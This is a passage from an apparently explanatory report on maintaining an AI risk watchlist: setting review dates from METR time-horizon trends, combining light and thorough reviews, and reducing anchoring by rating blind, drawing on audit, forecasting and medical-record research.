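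Suppose a keeper has decided to move an entry from "low" to "moderate" when the horizon reaches 108 hours, an invented figure equal to nearly three weeks of full-time work. The horizon would have to double twice from 27 hours, which takes 7.2 months at the current rate.

The same reasoning works for any threshold. After *t* months, the level will be the current level × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for *t* gives:

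time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed. The keeper then sets the expiry date at half the time to the threshold, which here is 3.6 months.

Half is a convention, but its margin is easy to describe. The horizon will reach the threshold exactly when the review is due if it doubles twice as fast as expected or, in this example, if the current horizon is really 54 hours and not 27.

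| Threshold | Reached in, if doubling takes 3.6 months | Review due after | Reached in, if doubling takes 7 months | Review due after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.0 months | 1.0 month | 4.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 54 hours | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 7.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 108 hours | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 14.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 432 hours | 14.4 months | 7.2 months | 28.0 months | 14.0 months |

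A watchlist keeper still using METR's 2025 figure would keep the rating for seven months. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would nearly reach the threshold by then.

Reviews become more frequent as the threshold gets closer. If the horizon is 54 hours at the first review, the next is due 1.8 months later, and the one after that 0.9 months later. Eventually the intervals become too short to be useful. The EU code gives 20 business days, about a month, as an appropriate minimum for most risks and types of test. Once the formula gives less than a month, the keeper should stop scheduling reviews and treat the threshold as about to be crossed.

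A distant threshold can make the interval between reviews too long. Few people should trust a trend far enough to leave an entry alone for 14 months, so the keeper also needs a maximum interval. Six months is reasonable, and it is the longest gap Anthropic allows between risk reports.

The formula also gives the warning time that an alert threshold like Google's provides. If the alert is set at half the critical level, a model just below the alert is one doubling away from the critical level. A doubling took seven months at METR's 2025 rate and takes 3.6 months now, so a developer that changed neither its alert thresholds nor its testing schedule over that period would have lost about half its warning time.

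Developers who follow the EU code already have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, and give their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample framework for the code with a section on these timelines. A keeper could use such estimates where they are public, or at least check a date from the formula against them.

### Where the formula fails

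The formula treats progress as smooth, but the public sees it in jumps, when developers release new models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, the longest METR had measured at the time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

If a keeper had set a 12-hour threshold when Opus 4.5 came out and used the seven-month doubling time, the formula would have put the crossing 8.8 months away and the review at 4.4 months, almost two months too late. The review would have been late for any threshold between about 8 and 12 hours, so the result doesn't depend on picking exactly 12 in hindsight.

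If the entry had called for a review whenever METR published a new longest horizon, someone would have looked at it in time. A better doubling time would not quite have been enough. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025. With that figure, the review would have been due after 2.8 months, still about nine days late.

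Events other than releases are also worth using as triggers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's framework, "critical" is the higher of two thresholds and includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had seen the decisive test results over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. No sensible review schedule would have caught this, and a trigger based on public releases would have fired too late.

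The doubling time can itself be out of date. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. So a keeper should give the doubling time its own source and date in the entry, like any other assumption.

The horizon's doubling time may keep falling. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month figure presumably reflects some of this speed-up already. But METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and better AI could add to it. If the horizon started doubling three times as fast as the keeper expected, it would reach 108 hours after 2.4 months, well before the review.

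The current level is even less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

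If the true horizon were 2.3 times METR's 27 hours, or about 62 hours, it would reach 108 hours in 2.9 months and the review would come too late. If it were 2.3 times lower than METR's figure, or about 12 hours, it would take 11.5 months. This error has its full effect if "108 hours" means 108 hours of real work. It matters less if the keeper defines the threshold as a score on METR's own scale, because the error would then affect the threshold and the current level alike.

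When testers publish a range, the keeper should calculate the expiry date from the more dangerous end. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already complete most of the available tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching a threshold of 108 hours would take almost 16 months from the bottom of that interval and less than three months from the top.

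Poor elicitation makes the current level look too low. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. If better tools would double the 27-hour horizon, the model is one doubling from the threshold instead of two. The keeper has lost the whole safety margin before the first review, even though the model hasn't changed.

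The same proportional rise in an indicator can be harder to achieve at some levels than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A rise in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the formula requires. A keeper who had extrapolated from the quick rise to 30 minutes would have predicted a five-hour horizon too early.

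People also disagree about whether METR's series is the right one to use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work, and slower growth. He finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate. If the starting level is divided by 33, reaching a given horizon takes about five more doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate.

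Which series should set the review date depends on what the entry claims. Hacking a server resembles METR's tasks, because the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. Running a secret research programme for a year is more like the messy work that Naam has in mind. If unsure, the keeper should use the faster series to set the date, because an unnecessary review takes a few minutes, while a late one can leave a wrong rating in place for months. The slower series can still count as evidence for the rating itself.

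Applying METR's doubling time to every entry would also be a mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on a fourth, for which it had limited data. The three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have put in the most effort. A keeper who tracks the ability to manipulate voters or plan laboratory work needs a separate trend, which may not exist.

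Some indicators can't double. In Devlin's entry, the score on the hacking exercises rose from 29 in October to 31 in November, and a score of 40 would call for a higher rating. Steady growth is a better guess here than doubling. At two more exercises a month, the score reaches 40 in 4.5 months, so a review is due in about nine weeks, on 21 January. Two results are very little to base a trend on, and one strong release could raise the score to 40 in a day.

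Other indicators have no trend, such as whether a developer's filters are on or whether anyone has reported a serious attack. For these, the keeper can decide how high a chance of staleness is acceptable and calculate how long a rating can stand. If 5% of correct ratings change each month and the keeper will accept a 15% chance that a rating is stale, the rating can stand for *n* months as long as 1 − 0.95^*n* is no more than 0.15, which gives a limit of 3.2 months. The limit depends heavily on the assumed rate of change. At 1% a month it would be 16 months, and at 10% only six weeks.

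### Frequent light reviews and rare thorough ones

A keeper with limited time can give every entry a light check each month or a thorough examination a few times a year. In the invented 40-entry watchlist, as before, 5% of correct ratings change each month and a thorough examination takes fifteen minutes. Suppose a light check takes three minutes and reliably catches half of all changes, such as those that show up in new test results, but never catches the other half, such as someone quietly switching off a filter.

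| Schedule | Hours a year | Share of ratings that are stale |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough review every month | 120 | None |
| Thorough review every six months | 20 | 12% on average |
| Light check every month | 24 | 26% after one year, 46% after two |
| Light check every month, replaced by a thorough review every sixth month | 40 | 6% on average |

Light checks alone take slightly more time than two thorough reviews a year and do much worse, because the changes they can't catch accumulate. Adding light checks to the two thorough reviews takes 20 more hours and halves the number of stale ratings. The combination takes a third of the time that monthly thorough reviews would.

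The result would be different if light checks missed changes at random. If each check had an even chance of catching any stale rating, a change missed in March would probably be caught in April or May. Only about 5% of ratings would then be stale after each monthly check, and light checks alone would beat thorough reviews every six months. The value of a light check therefore depends mainly on whether it keeps missing the same changes, as a saturated test does however often someone runs it.

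OpenAI and the EU code both combine routine tests with more thorough ones. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its Preparedness Framework covers, and uses periodic "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse a model, to check that the automated tests still work. Under the code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. If the results are worrying, they carry out a broader or full assessment.

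Anthropic's experience in 2024 is the best evidence from a developer that reviews can be too frequent. But Anthropic was describing comprehensive tests, and AI progress was slower then. At Greenblatt's doubling time of 185 days for 2024, METR's time horizon grew about twofold in six months. At the current rate, it grows 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three. A three-month interval now allows almost as much change as a six-month interval did when Anthropic adopted it. Faster progress hasn't made testing any quicker, so a developer that wants the same protection has to test more often or find light checks it can trust between thorough reviews.

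A light check should not extend a rating's expiry date. If Devlin spends three minutes on the cyberattack entry on 5 January and finds nothing new, the entry can show "light check 5 January", but the rating should still expire on 21 January. Otherwise repeated light checks could keep a rating current indefinitely without anyone examining the evidence properly.

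## Rating an entry again, with or without sight of the last rating

A rater who sees last month's rating will probably stay closer to it than the evidence warrants, but will also make fewer needless changes. The best evidence for both effects is a randomised experiment on auditors. It suggests that a keeper should hide the old rating while someone rates the entry, then reveal it before publishing the new one.

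### Four reasons for writing the same number

Suppose M. Devlin reviews the cyberattack entry on 21 January, when it expires, and writes 8% again. The risk may not have changed. But Devlin may have skimmed the evidence, or read it carefully but adjusted too little from 8%. Devlin may even think the chance is now 13% but keep 8% to avoid looking inconsistent.

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
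|---|---|
| The risk has not changed | People who have never seen the 8% also arrive at about 8% from the January evidence. |
| Inattention | Devlin can't say what the newest test result was, or never opened the file. |
| Anchoring | Raters first see a number that they know is random, then read the same evidence, and their ratings still end up closer to that number. |
| Wish to look consistent | Devlin gives a higher number in private, or when the old rating is someone else's. |

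A reader of the published list can't make any of these observations. In a survey described in the Journal of Accountancy, auditors recalled 157 risks from recent audits, and auditors had also identified almost all of them the year before. The companies' risks may have been that stable, or the auditors may have started from the previous year's list.

The causes also need different remedies. Hiding the old rating weakens anchoring and prevents copying, but an inattentive rater can still guess. Someone who wants to look consistent will remember the old number even if the form hides it, so a different person should rate the entry.

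### Anchoring in the laboratory

In 1995 the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked people about 15 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. Participants judged whether each quantity was above or below a number that was clearly too high or too low, then gave their own estimate. Their estimates shifted toward the number they had seen.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four of the questions with random assignment, in a project that tested 6,344 people in 36 samples. The anchoring effect appeared for every question in every sample. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the average guesses for one question, the number of babies born each day in the United States. People who saw the low number guessed about 3,200, and people who saw the high one guessed about 26,700. The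 true figure is around 10,000.

The gap between the two groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question. If estimates follow a bell curve, even the smallest gap means about 88% of the high group gave estimates above the low group's average.

Watchlist raters should be harder to sway than the laboratory participants. Most people have little idea how many babies are born in a day, whereas Devlin can read test results and incident reports. The old rating is also a better guide than an arbitrary number, because someone based it on evidence. The laboratory work shows that anchoring is real, but not how much it affects an informed rater who sees a sensible earlier rating.

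### Auditors who start from last year's ratings

Auditors do something much closer to keeping a watchlist. Each year they rate the risks that a client's accounts contain serious errors, and many use forms already filled in with last year's ratings. *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018) reports an experiment in which auditors with prefilled forms were worse at spotting changed risks than auditors with blank ones. Those with prefilled forms kept last year's rating more often and worked faster.

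In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) repeated the experiment with 111 auditors who averaged about 14 months' experience. Each auditor read about a client's current circumstances and rated 19 risks from 1 to 5. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had not changed.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to prefilled or blank forms. About half of each group also received guidance from their imaginary employer to concentrate on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. The guidance explained that this mattered because missing an increase can let errors through and missing a decrease wastes work.

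The last two columns below apply the auditors' success rates to one month of the invented 40-entry watchlist, in which the correct rating changes for two entries and stays the same for the other 38.

| Form | Changed risks moved the right way (of 14) | Unchanged risks kept the same (of 5) | Watchlist changes missed (of 2) | False changes on the watchlist (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | 7.39 | 4.57 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
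| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Prefilled, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

Without guidance, auditors with blank forms caught 70% of the changes and those with prefilled forms caught 53%. But auditors with blank forms also changed far more ratings that should have stayed the same. On the watchlist, blank forms would catch about one extra real change every three months and add about 11 false changes every month. Blank forms would reduce total errors only if more than 62% of the ratings needed to change, as 74% did in the experiment.

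These figures probably overstate how badly blank forms perform. An auditor got credit for any move in the right direction on a changed risk, but had to choose exactly last year's number on an unchanged one, so writing 4 instead of 3 counted as an error. Still, the difference is so large that a keeper who blanks the rating field every month should expect many spurious changes.

Both groups could open last year's ratings in a separate file, so the experiment tested prefilling the box rather than hiding the old rating. An auditor who looked up last year's 3 before filling in a blank box may have been anchored too. Hiding the old rating completely could have a larger effect.

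Auditors seem to have kept the old ratings partly to save effort. Among those who cared less than average about accuracy, auditors with prefilled forms missed 3.4 more of the 14 changed risks than auditors without them. Among those who cared more than average, the difference was only 0.6, which could be due to chance. Prefilled forms also worsened ratings more among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure. Bonner and Majors did not randomly assign these attitudes, so this part of their evidence is correlational. But it suggests that prefilled forms do harm partly because they give tired or uncertain people an easy answer.

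*Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk* describes a smaller experiment in which 64 practising auditors planned how to look for fraud, some without knowing the previous year's plan. Those who knew the plan anchored on it. On high-risk audits, those who didn't know it were more likely to want advice from a forensic specialist. That suggests they thought harder about the problem, but it doesn't show that they would have found more fraud.

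### Economic forecasts and medical notes

Professional economists also keep their forecasts too close to recent figures, even though they make forecasts every month and soon find out how wrong they were. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, compared average forecasts with the results for ten monthly US economic series between the early 1990s and 2006. In eight of the ten, the results tended to be further from recent values than the forecasts were.

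They treat each forecast as a mixture of an unbiased prediction and the recent value:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × unbiased prediction + *w* × recent value

The weight *w* on last month's value was about 40% for consumer confidence and 20% for retail sales. If consumer confidence was 90 last month and the unbiased prediction for this month is 100, economists will forecast about 96.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly chose which economists would see the recent figures. Campbell and Sharpe point out that forecasters' incentives could also explain the pattern, for example if staying near a well-known figure is safer for their reputations. The anchor is also the last published statistic, not the economist's own last forecast, so the closest equivalent on a watchlist is a rater who predicts a test score too close to the previous one.

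Interest rates responded only to the unpredictable part of each surprise, which shows that bond traders allowed for the bias. Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, also found that economic forecasts were anchored, but concluded that stock traders did not allow for it. Readers of an AI watchlist have a harder task than either group, because traders can compare hundreds of forecasts with results, while there are no repeated AI catastrophes to show readers how far to adjust an estimate of 8%.

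Doctors copy a lot of old text into new notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed 104 million notes from one US health system in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022). They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, half of all the words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

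The link between copying and error is less clear. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied an intensive care unit where copied text grew from 42% to 56% of trainee doctors' notes between 2017 and 2022. They checked the copied passages in 173 notes against test results, orders and medication records and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. One doctor had copied "No new imaging" from a two-day-old note, although the patient had been X-rayed twice in the previous 24 hours.

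But Grattan and colleagues checked only copied text, so they can't say whether typed text would have had fewer errors. Notes with a larger share of copied text did not have more errors overall, but they did have more outdated statements, which are the errors that matter most for a watchlist. That correlation was weak, at 0.22.

*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) reviewed cases in which doctors had missed a diagnosis. Doctors had copied earlier notes into the visit's record in 7.4% of these cases, according to a summary by the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2013). Without the same figure for correct diagnoses, we can't tell whether copying contributed to the mistakes.

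All four medical studies are observational, and they mostly concern carryover (leaving old text in place without reviewing it) rather than anchoring (weighing new evidence but adjusting too little). For example, in interviews reported in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted that they sometimes forgot to update text they had copied.

Steinkamp and colleagues defend copying as a sensible response to badly designed records. Some facts stay true for years, and the simplest way to keep them visible is to copy them into the latest note. They warn that banning copying would leave those facts scattered across old documents. A watchlist's keeper can avoid this by carrying forward the claim, the assumptions and the conditions for changing the rating. The keeper can then clear the rating, the reason for leaving it unchanged and every date that someone needs to confirm.

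### What the old rating is worth

The strongest reason to show raters the old rating is that it contains information. Suppose a rating made from scratch is typically wrong by 3 percentage points, last month's was too, and the correct probability typically moves by 1.5 points in a month. If these errors and movements are independent, the most accurate estimate is a weighted average of the new and old ratings, in which

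weight on the old rating = *n*² ÷ (*n*² + *o*² + *m*²)

Here *n* is the typical error of the new rating, *o* is the typical error of the old rating, and *m* is the typical movement between the two. With these figures, the old rating should get a weight of 9 ÷ (9 + 9 + 2.25), or 44%. Averaging it in at that weight reduces the typical error from 3 points to about 2.2. If six months have passed and each month's movement is independent, the weight falls to 29%.

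Staying near last month's rating can be reasonable, but the rater has to form the new rating without seeing the old one. Otherwise, the old rating counts twice, first by influencing the new rating and again when the two are averaged. For example, if seeing the old rating pulls the new one 40% of the way toward it, and the average then gives the old rating a weight of 44%, the old rating ends up with about two-thirds of the total weight.

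The formula also assumes that probabilities change gradually. If a developer switches off a filter and the correct probability jumps from 8% to 20%, the weighted average is only about 15%. A rater who has found the reason for a jump should use the new rating alone.

Anchoring is still much less harmful than carryover, which leaves an old error fully in place. If an old rating is 5 points too low and each rater is pulled 40% of the way towards the previous number, the error falls to 2 points after one review and 0.8 after two. With reviews every six months, the ratings stay too low for a year, but they do recover.

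### How well the remedies work

Reminders don't seem to help. Bonner and colleagues reminded auditors to be sceptical and not to rely on earlier audits, but this had no effect on how often prefilled forms misled them. Adding an example from the task made no difference either.

More specific guidance worked better. When Bonner and Majors asked auditors to focus on the direction of each change, those with prefilled forms caught on average 1.9 more of the 14 changed risks and did about as well as before on the unchanged ones. The guidance takes a minute to read, so it is worth using whatever else the watchlist's keeper does. The evidence that it narrows the gap between prefilled and blank forms is weaker, with a one-sided p-value of 0.063.

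**Blind re-rating** means rating an entry from its evidence without seeing the previous rating. The closest measured effect comes from the blank forms, so blind re-rating probably also catches more real changes but needs another step to remove false ones.

Averaging ratings from two independent raters reduces noise. If each rating is typically off by 3 points, the average is typically off by about 2.1. That is slightly better than using last month's rating, and it doesn't carry over last month's mistakes. But it takes twice as much time, and it doesn't help if both raters rely on the same saturated test.

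**Arguing the opposite** means listing reasons why the old rating might be wrong. Psychologists have found that this weakens anchoring in laboratory tasks, but it can also lead raters to overcorrect. Bonner and Majors decided not to ask auditors who had kept a rating whether they wanted to change it, for fear that they would change correct ratings. Asking for the best reason to raise the rating and the best reason to lower it is safer, because this doesn't imply that the rating should change.

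Writing the evidence summary before choosing a rating should help, because an auditor who already leans towards last year's rating needs only a few facts that support it, while one who has no rating in mind has to look more widely. But Bonner and Majors prefilled both the evidence and the ratings, so their experiment can't separate their effects. A keeper who hides the old rating but leaves last month's summary on the page may not gain much.

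### Rating blind, then revealing the old rating

The procedure below combines these remedies. It uses the blind rating to catch changes and the old rating to remove false ones.

1. Someone other than the rater prepares a file with the claim, the latest evidence, the state of each assumption and the conditions for changing the rating. They remove the old rating, the old reason for no change and any phrase that gives the rating away, such as "remains low". If a language model helps to prepare the file, it shouldn't see the old rating either, since language models can be anchored too.
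2. The rater summarises the evidence, including the best reason for a higher probability and the best reason for a lower one.
3. The rater records a probability and can't edit it afterwards.
4. The keeper reveals the old rating with its date, evidence and reasons.
5. The rater explains any gap. The explanation has to name new evidence, a failed assumption, a mistake in one of the ratings, or a different judgment of the same evidence.
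6. The keeper publishes the final rating and keeps the blind one on file.

Devlin can't rate the cyberattack entry without being influenced by the last rating, because Devlin remembers the 8%. Suppose a colleague, R. Sato, rates it instead. The best public model now completes 36 of the 50 hacking exercises, up from 31 in November. The filters are still on, and nobody has reported an attack by an AI system acting alone. Sato writes 13%, and the keeper then reveals Devlin's 8%.

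The gap matters because it takes the entry past 10%, the upper limit for "low". But if both ratings are typically wrong by 3 points, a gap of at least 5 points will appear about one time in four even when nothing has changed, so Sato has to look for a reason for the gap. If the five newly completed exercises all involve breaking into well-defended company networks, which no model could do in November, Sato should keep the 13%.

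If Sato can't find anything of that kind, the two raters have probably judged similar evidence differently. The formula then gives a rating of about 11%. The keeper should record this as a change of judgment, so that readers don't mistake it for a rise in the risk.

Raters can still invent a reason to return to the old rating once they see it, so the keeper needs the blind ratings on file to check for this. If 12 blind ratings differed noticeably from the old ones and all 12 final ratings went back to the old numbers, showing raters the old ratings is removing most of the benefit of rating blind.

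The procedure is too slow for monthly light checks, so a keeper should use it only for thorough reviews. In the invented watchlist, preparing the files might add five minutes per review, or nearly seven hours a year if each entry gets two thorough reviews. A small team can limit a second blind rating to entries near the boundary between two levels, where ordinary disagreement is most likely to change the published level.

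### Testing the procedure on a watchlist

The auditors, economists and doctors in these studies were not rating AI risks, so a watchlist keeper who wants to know how much hiding the previous rating helps should run a trial. The simplest version uses old entries where later evidence has shown whether and when the correct rating changed. Raters who have never worked on those entries receive the evidence one month at a time. For each rater, a computer randomly picks which entries come with the previous rating.

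The keeper then compares how many months each group takes to move a rating in the right direction after a real change. The trial also needs entries that should not have changed, because otherwise a group could look good by changing every rating. Adding a group that sees a number it knows is random would separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of the information in a real rating.

A trial on a single live watchlist would take too long. If hiding the last rating raised the share of changes caught within a month from 53% to 70%, as blank forms did for the auditors, the trial would need about 125 changed entries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two real changes a month, collecting that many would take more than ten years. With old entries, 13 raters could supply the same number of judgments if each rated 20 changed entries and about as many unchanged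 ones.

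## How often and how far to revise a probability

In what is probably the largest study of how people revise real forecasts, the most accurate forecasters revised often and usually by small amounts. Their revisions were small mainly because they had started close to the right number, so their example is not a reason for a watchlist's keeper to aim for small revisions. The bigger risks are leaving a rating unchanged while weak evidence adds up over months and failing to lower probabilities as their deadlines approach.

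### Scoring a probability

If Devlin rates the chance of a serious AI-run cyberattack at 8% and one happens, Devlin wasn't necessarily wrong, because events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen. Only a large set of forecasts can separate good judgment from luck. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and 50% always scores 0.5. Devlin's 8% would score 0.01 if no attack happened and 1.69 if one did.

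Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. If the correct probability is 13%, a forecast of 8% will score worse by an average of 2 × (0.13 − 0.08)², or 0.005. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a 30-point error has 36 times the penalty of a 5-point error. This is a reason to look first for ratings that may be badly out of date. But the penalty for missing a rise from 1% to 6% is the same as for missing a rise from 45% to 50%, and for a catastrophe the first rise matters much more to anyone deciding how many precautions to take.

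Many people leave out the 2, which halves every score. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* uses that version. It reports that the combined predictions about AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored 0.203, only moderately better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. On the scale used here, 0.203 would be 0.41.

### What accurate forecasters did

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 volunteers, who together answered 481 questions, mostly about world politics. Half the questions were open for 81 days or less.

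Forecasters could revise whenever they liked. The organisers carried each forecast forward and scored it every day until the forecaster revised it, so failing to keep up with a question continued to hurt the forecaster's score. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and the average revision was 20 percentage points.

The researchers separately measured three habits: how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved them, and how often they deliberately re-entered the same number. They measured each habit on half of a forecaster's questions and used it to predict accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run on one set of questions could not create a link between habit and accuracy. The table gives the predicted Brier score (lower is better) for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit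 and average on the other two. Someone average on all three habits has a predicted score of 0.36.

| Habit | Below average | Predicted score | Above average | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that restate the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Someone who always put 55.8% on the right answer would score 0.39, and someone who always put 59.4% on it would score 0.33. That gap is modest for one habit, but it is larger when both habits are combined. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions scored 0.29 on average, against 0.43 for those who made rare, large ones.

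Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than others at first, but became more accurate than them as a question went on. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so they probably improved because they kept finding new information. Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast and had less to correct afterwards.

For a watchlist, the result on frequency is the closest thing to a measurement of the harm from carrying old judgments forward. When a forecaster forgot about a question, the old number stood, and that person appears in the data as someone who rarely revised. Restating a number, by contrast, was an active choice, more like a reaffirmation, although nobody knows whether the forecaster had looked at any evidence first.

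The evidence that restating goes with worse forecasts is also much weaker. The effect is small, and once the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, it could easily have been due to chance. Among 175 *superforecasters*, the top 2% of each season, who went on to work in teams, the estimated effect was slightly larger, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. This evidence is too weak for a keeper to treat a run of reaffirmed ratings as a sign of bad judgment.

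Restating a probability seemed to do more harm in the middle and at the end of the period a question was open than at the start. One possible reason is that forecasters should usually have lowered their probabilities as time ran out, since 73% of the questions depended on a deadline and ended with nothing having happened. If so, restating should have hurt most on those questions, but the estimated harm was less than half as large there as on the others. Both estimates are too uncertain to settle whether this explanation is right.

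### Would smaller revisions help?

The researchers didn't assign anyone to revise often or by small amounts, so these habits may only be signs of a good forecaster. They did randomly assign about half the participants to an hour of training, which improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller and 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance.

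Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that the training taught people to average conflicting evidence, such as two polls with different leaders, and to check how often similar events had happened. Nobody told them to make smaller revisions, but someone who begins with a sensible base rate is less likely to need a 40-point correction later.

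Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training. That figure is less certain than the benefit itself because they randomly assigned training but not revision size. The estimate therefore assumes that nothing else, such as extra care, made people both more accurate and less likely to make large revisions.

The researchers tested this more directly with a simulation. They made all of each forecaster's actual revisions larger or smaller by a fixed percentage, then rescored the final forecasts. With revisions 30% larger, someone who had moved from 25% to 45% would have moved to 51%. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3% on average, while making them smaller worsened scores by up to 4%. So the forecasters had revised slightly too little, and a rule such as "never move more than five points" would have made their forecasts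 worse.

A different check on the same forecasts, based on how much they moved back and forth, suggested that forecasters revised them too much. Forecasters can revise both too much and too little, for example by overreacting to headlines for weeks and then moving too little when the answer becomes clear.

Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, or roughly one every two to three weeks on a typical question, so checking a watchlist entry monthly is not excessive by their standards. But revising more often seemed to help them less than it helped ordinary forecasters, who often revised only once.

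World politics may also move more gradually than AI risk. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which produce a few very informative results. A new model or a failed safeguard can be much more like a trial result than a slow change in public opinion, and in those cases a large revision is correct.

### Professionals who leave forecasts alone

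Some professional forecasters also let their numbers go out of date, though they presumably have more at stake than the volunteers did. *Inattentive Professional Forecasters* (Le Bihan and Andrade, 2010) found that about 20% of participants in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters were inattentive to new information in any quarter. Another version of the paper (Andrade and Le Bihan, 2010) adds that forecasters disagreed even when they did update, so inattention can't be the only reason their numbers differ.

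Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, studied monthly forecasts of US inflation on Bloomberg's financial data service from 2010 to 2019. Each forecast covered a full calendar year, so each month's data determined part of the final figure. Yet on average only 43% of forecasters revised their forecast in a given month. If each had an independent 43% chance of revising every month, 19% would go a quarter without a change, which is close to the European figure.

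An inflation forecast can stay unchanged even when the forecaster is keeping up with the news, because forecasts are given to one decimal place and a month's news may be too small to change the number. But the share of forecasters who revised fell as the end of the year approached, even though they had more data. Their errors also shrank more slowly than those of a crude forecast that assumed the latest monthly figure would continue. Some forecasters were evidently leaving useful information out of their published numbers.

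Professional forecasters can have reasons to leave a forecast unchanged. *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, a research summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, points out that a new forecast can mean updating models and justifying the change to supervisors or clients, and that someone who revises too often can look indecisive. Bloomberg's forecasters also publish under their institutions' names and can see the average forecast, and those close to the average were less likely to revise. A watchlist rater who can see what other organisations have published may also be inclined to stay close to it, even if the entry's own last rating is hidden.

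When people put off revising, the eventual revision combines new evidence with everything they had left out. Baley and Turen argue that this makes forecasters appear to overreact to the latest news. On a watchlist, a jump from 10% to 25% in June may include five months of evidence that nobody had entered. If the published reason mentions only an incident in June, readers will think it mattered more than it did. The keeper should also list the older evidence, with its dates.

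Averaging several people's forecasts doesn't fix slow updating. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites two earlier results on economic forecasts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that average forecasts adjust too slowly to new information, and Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news even though the average underreacts.

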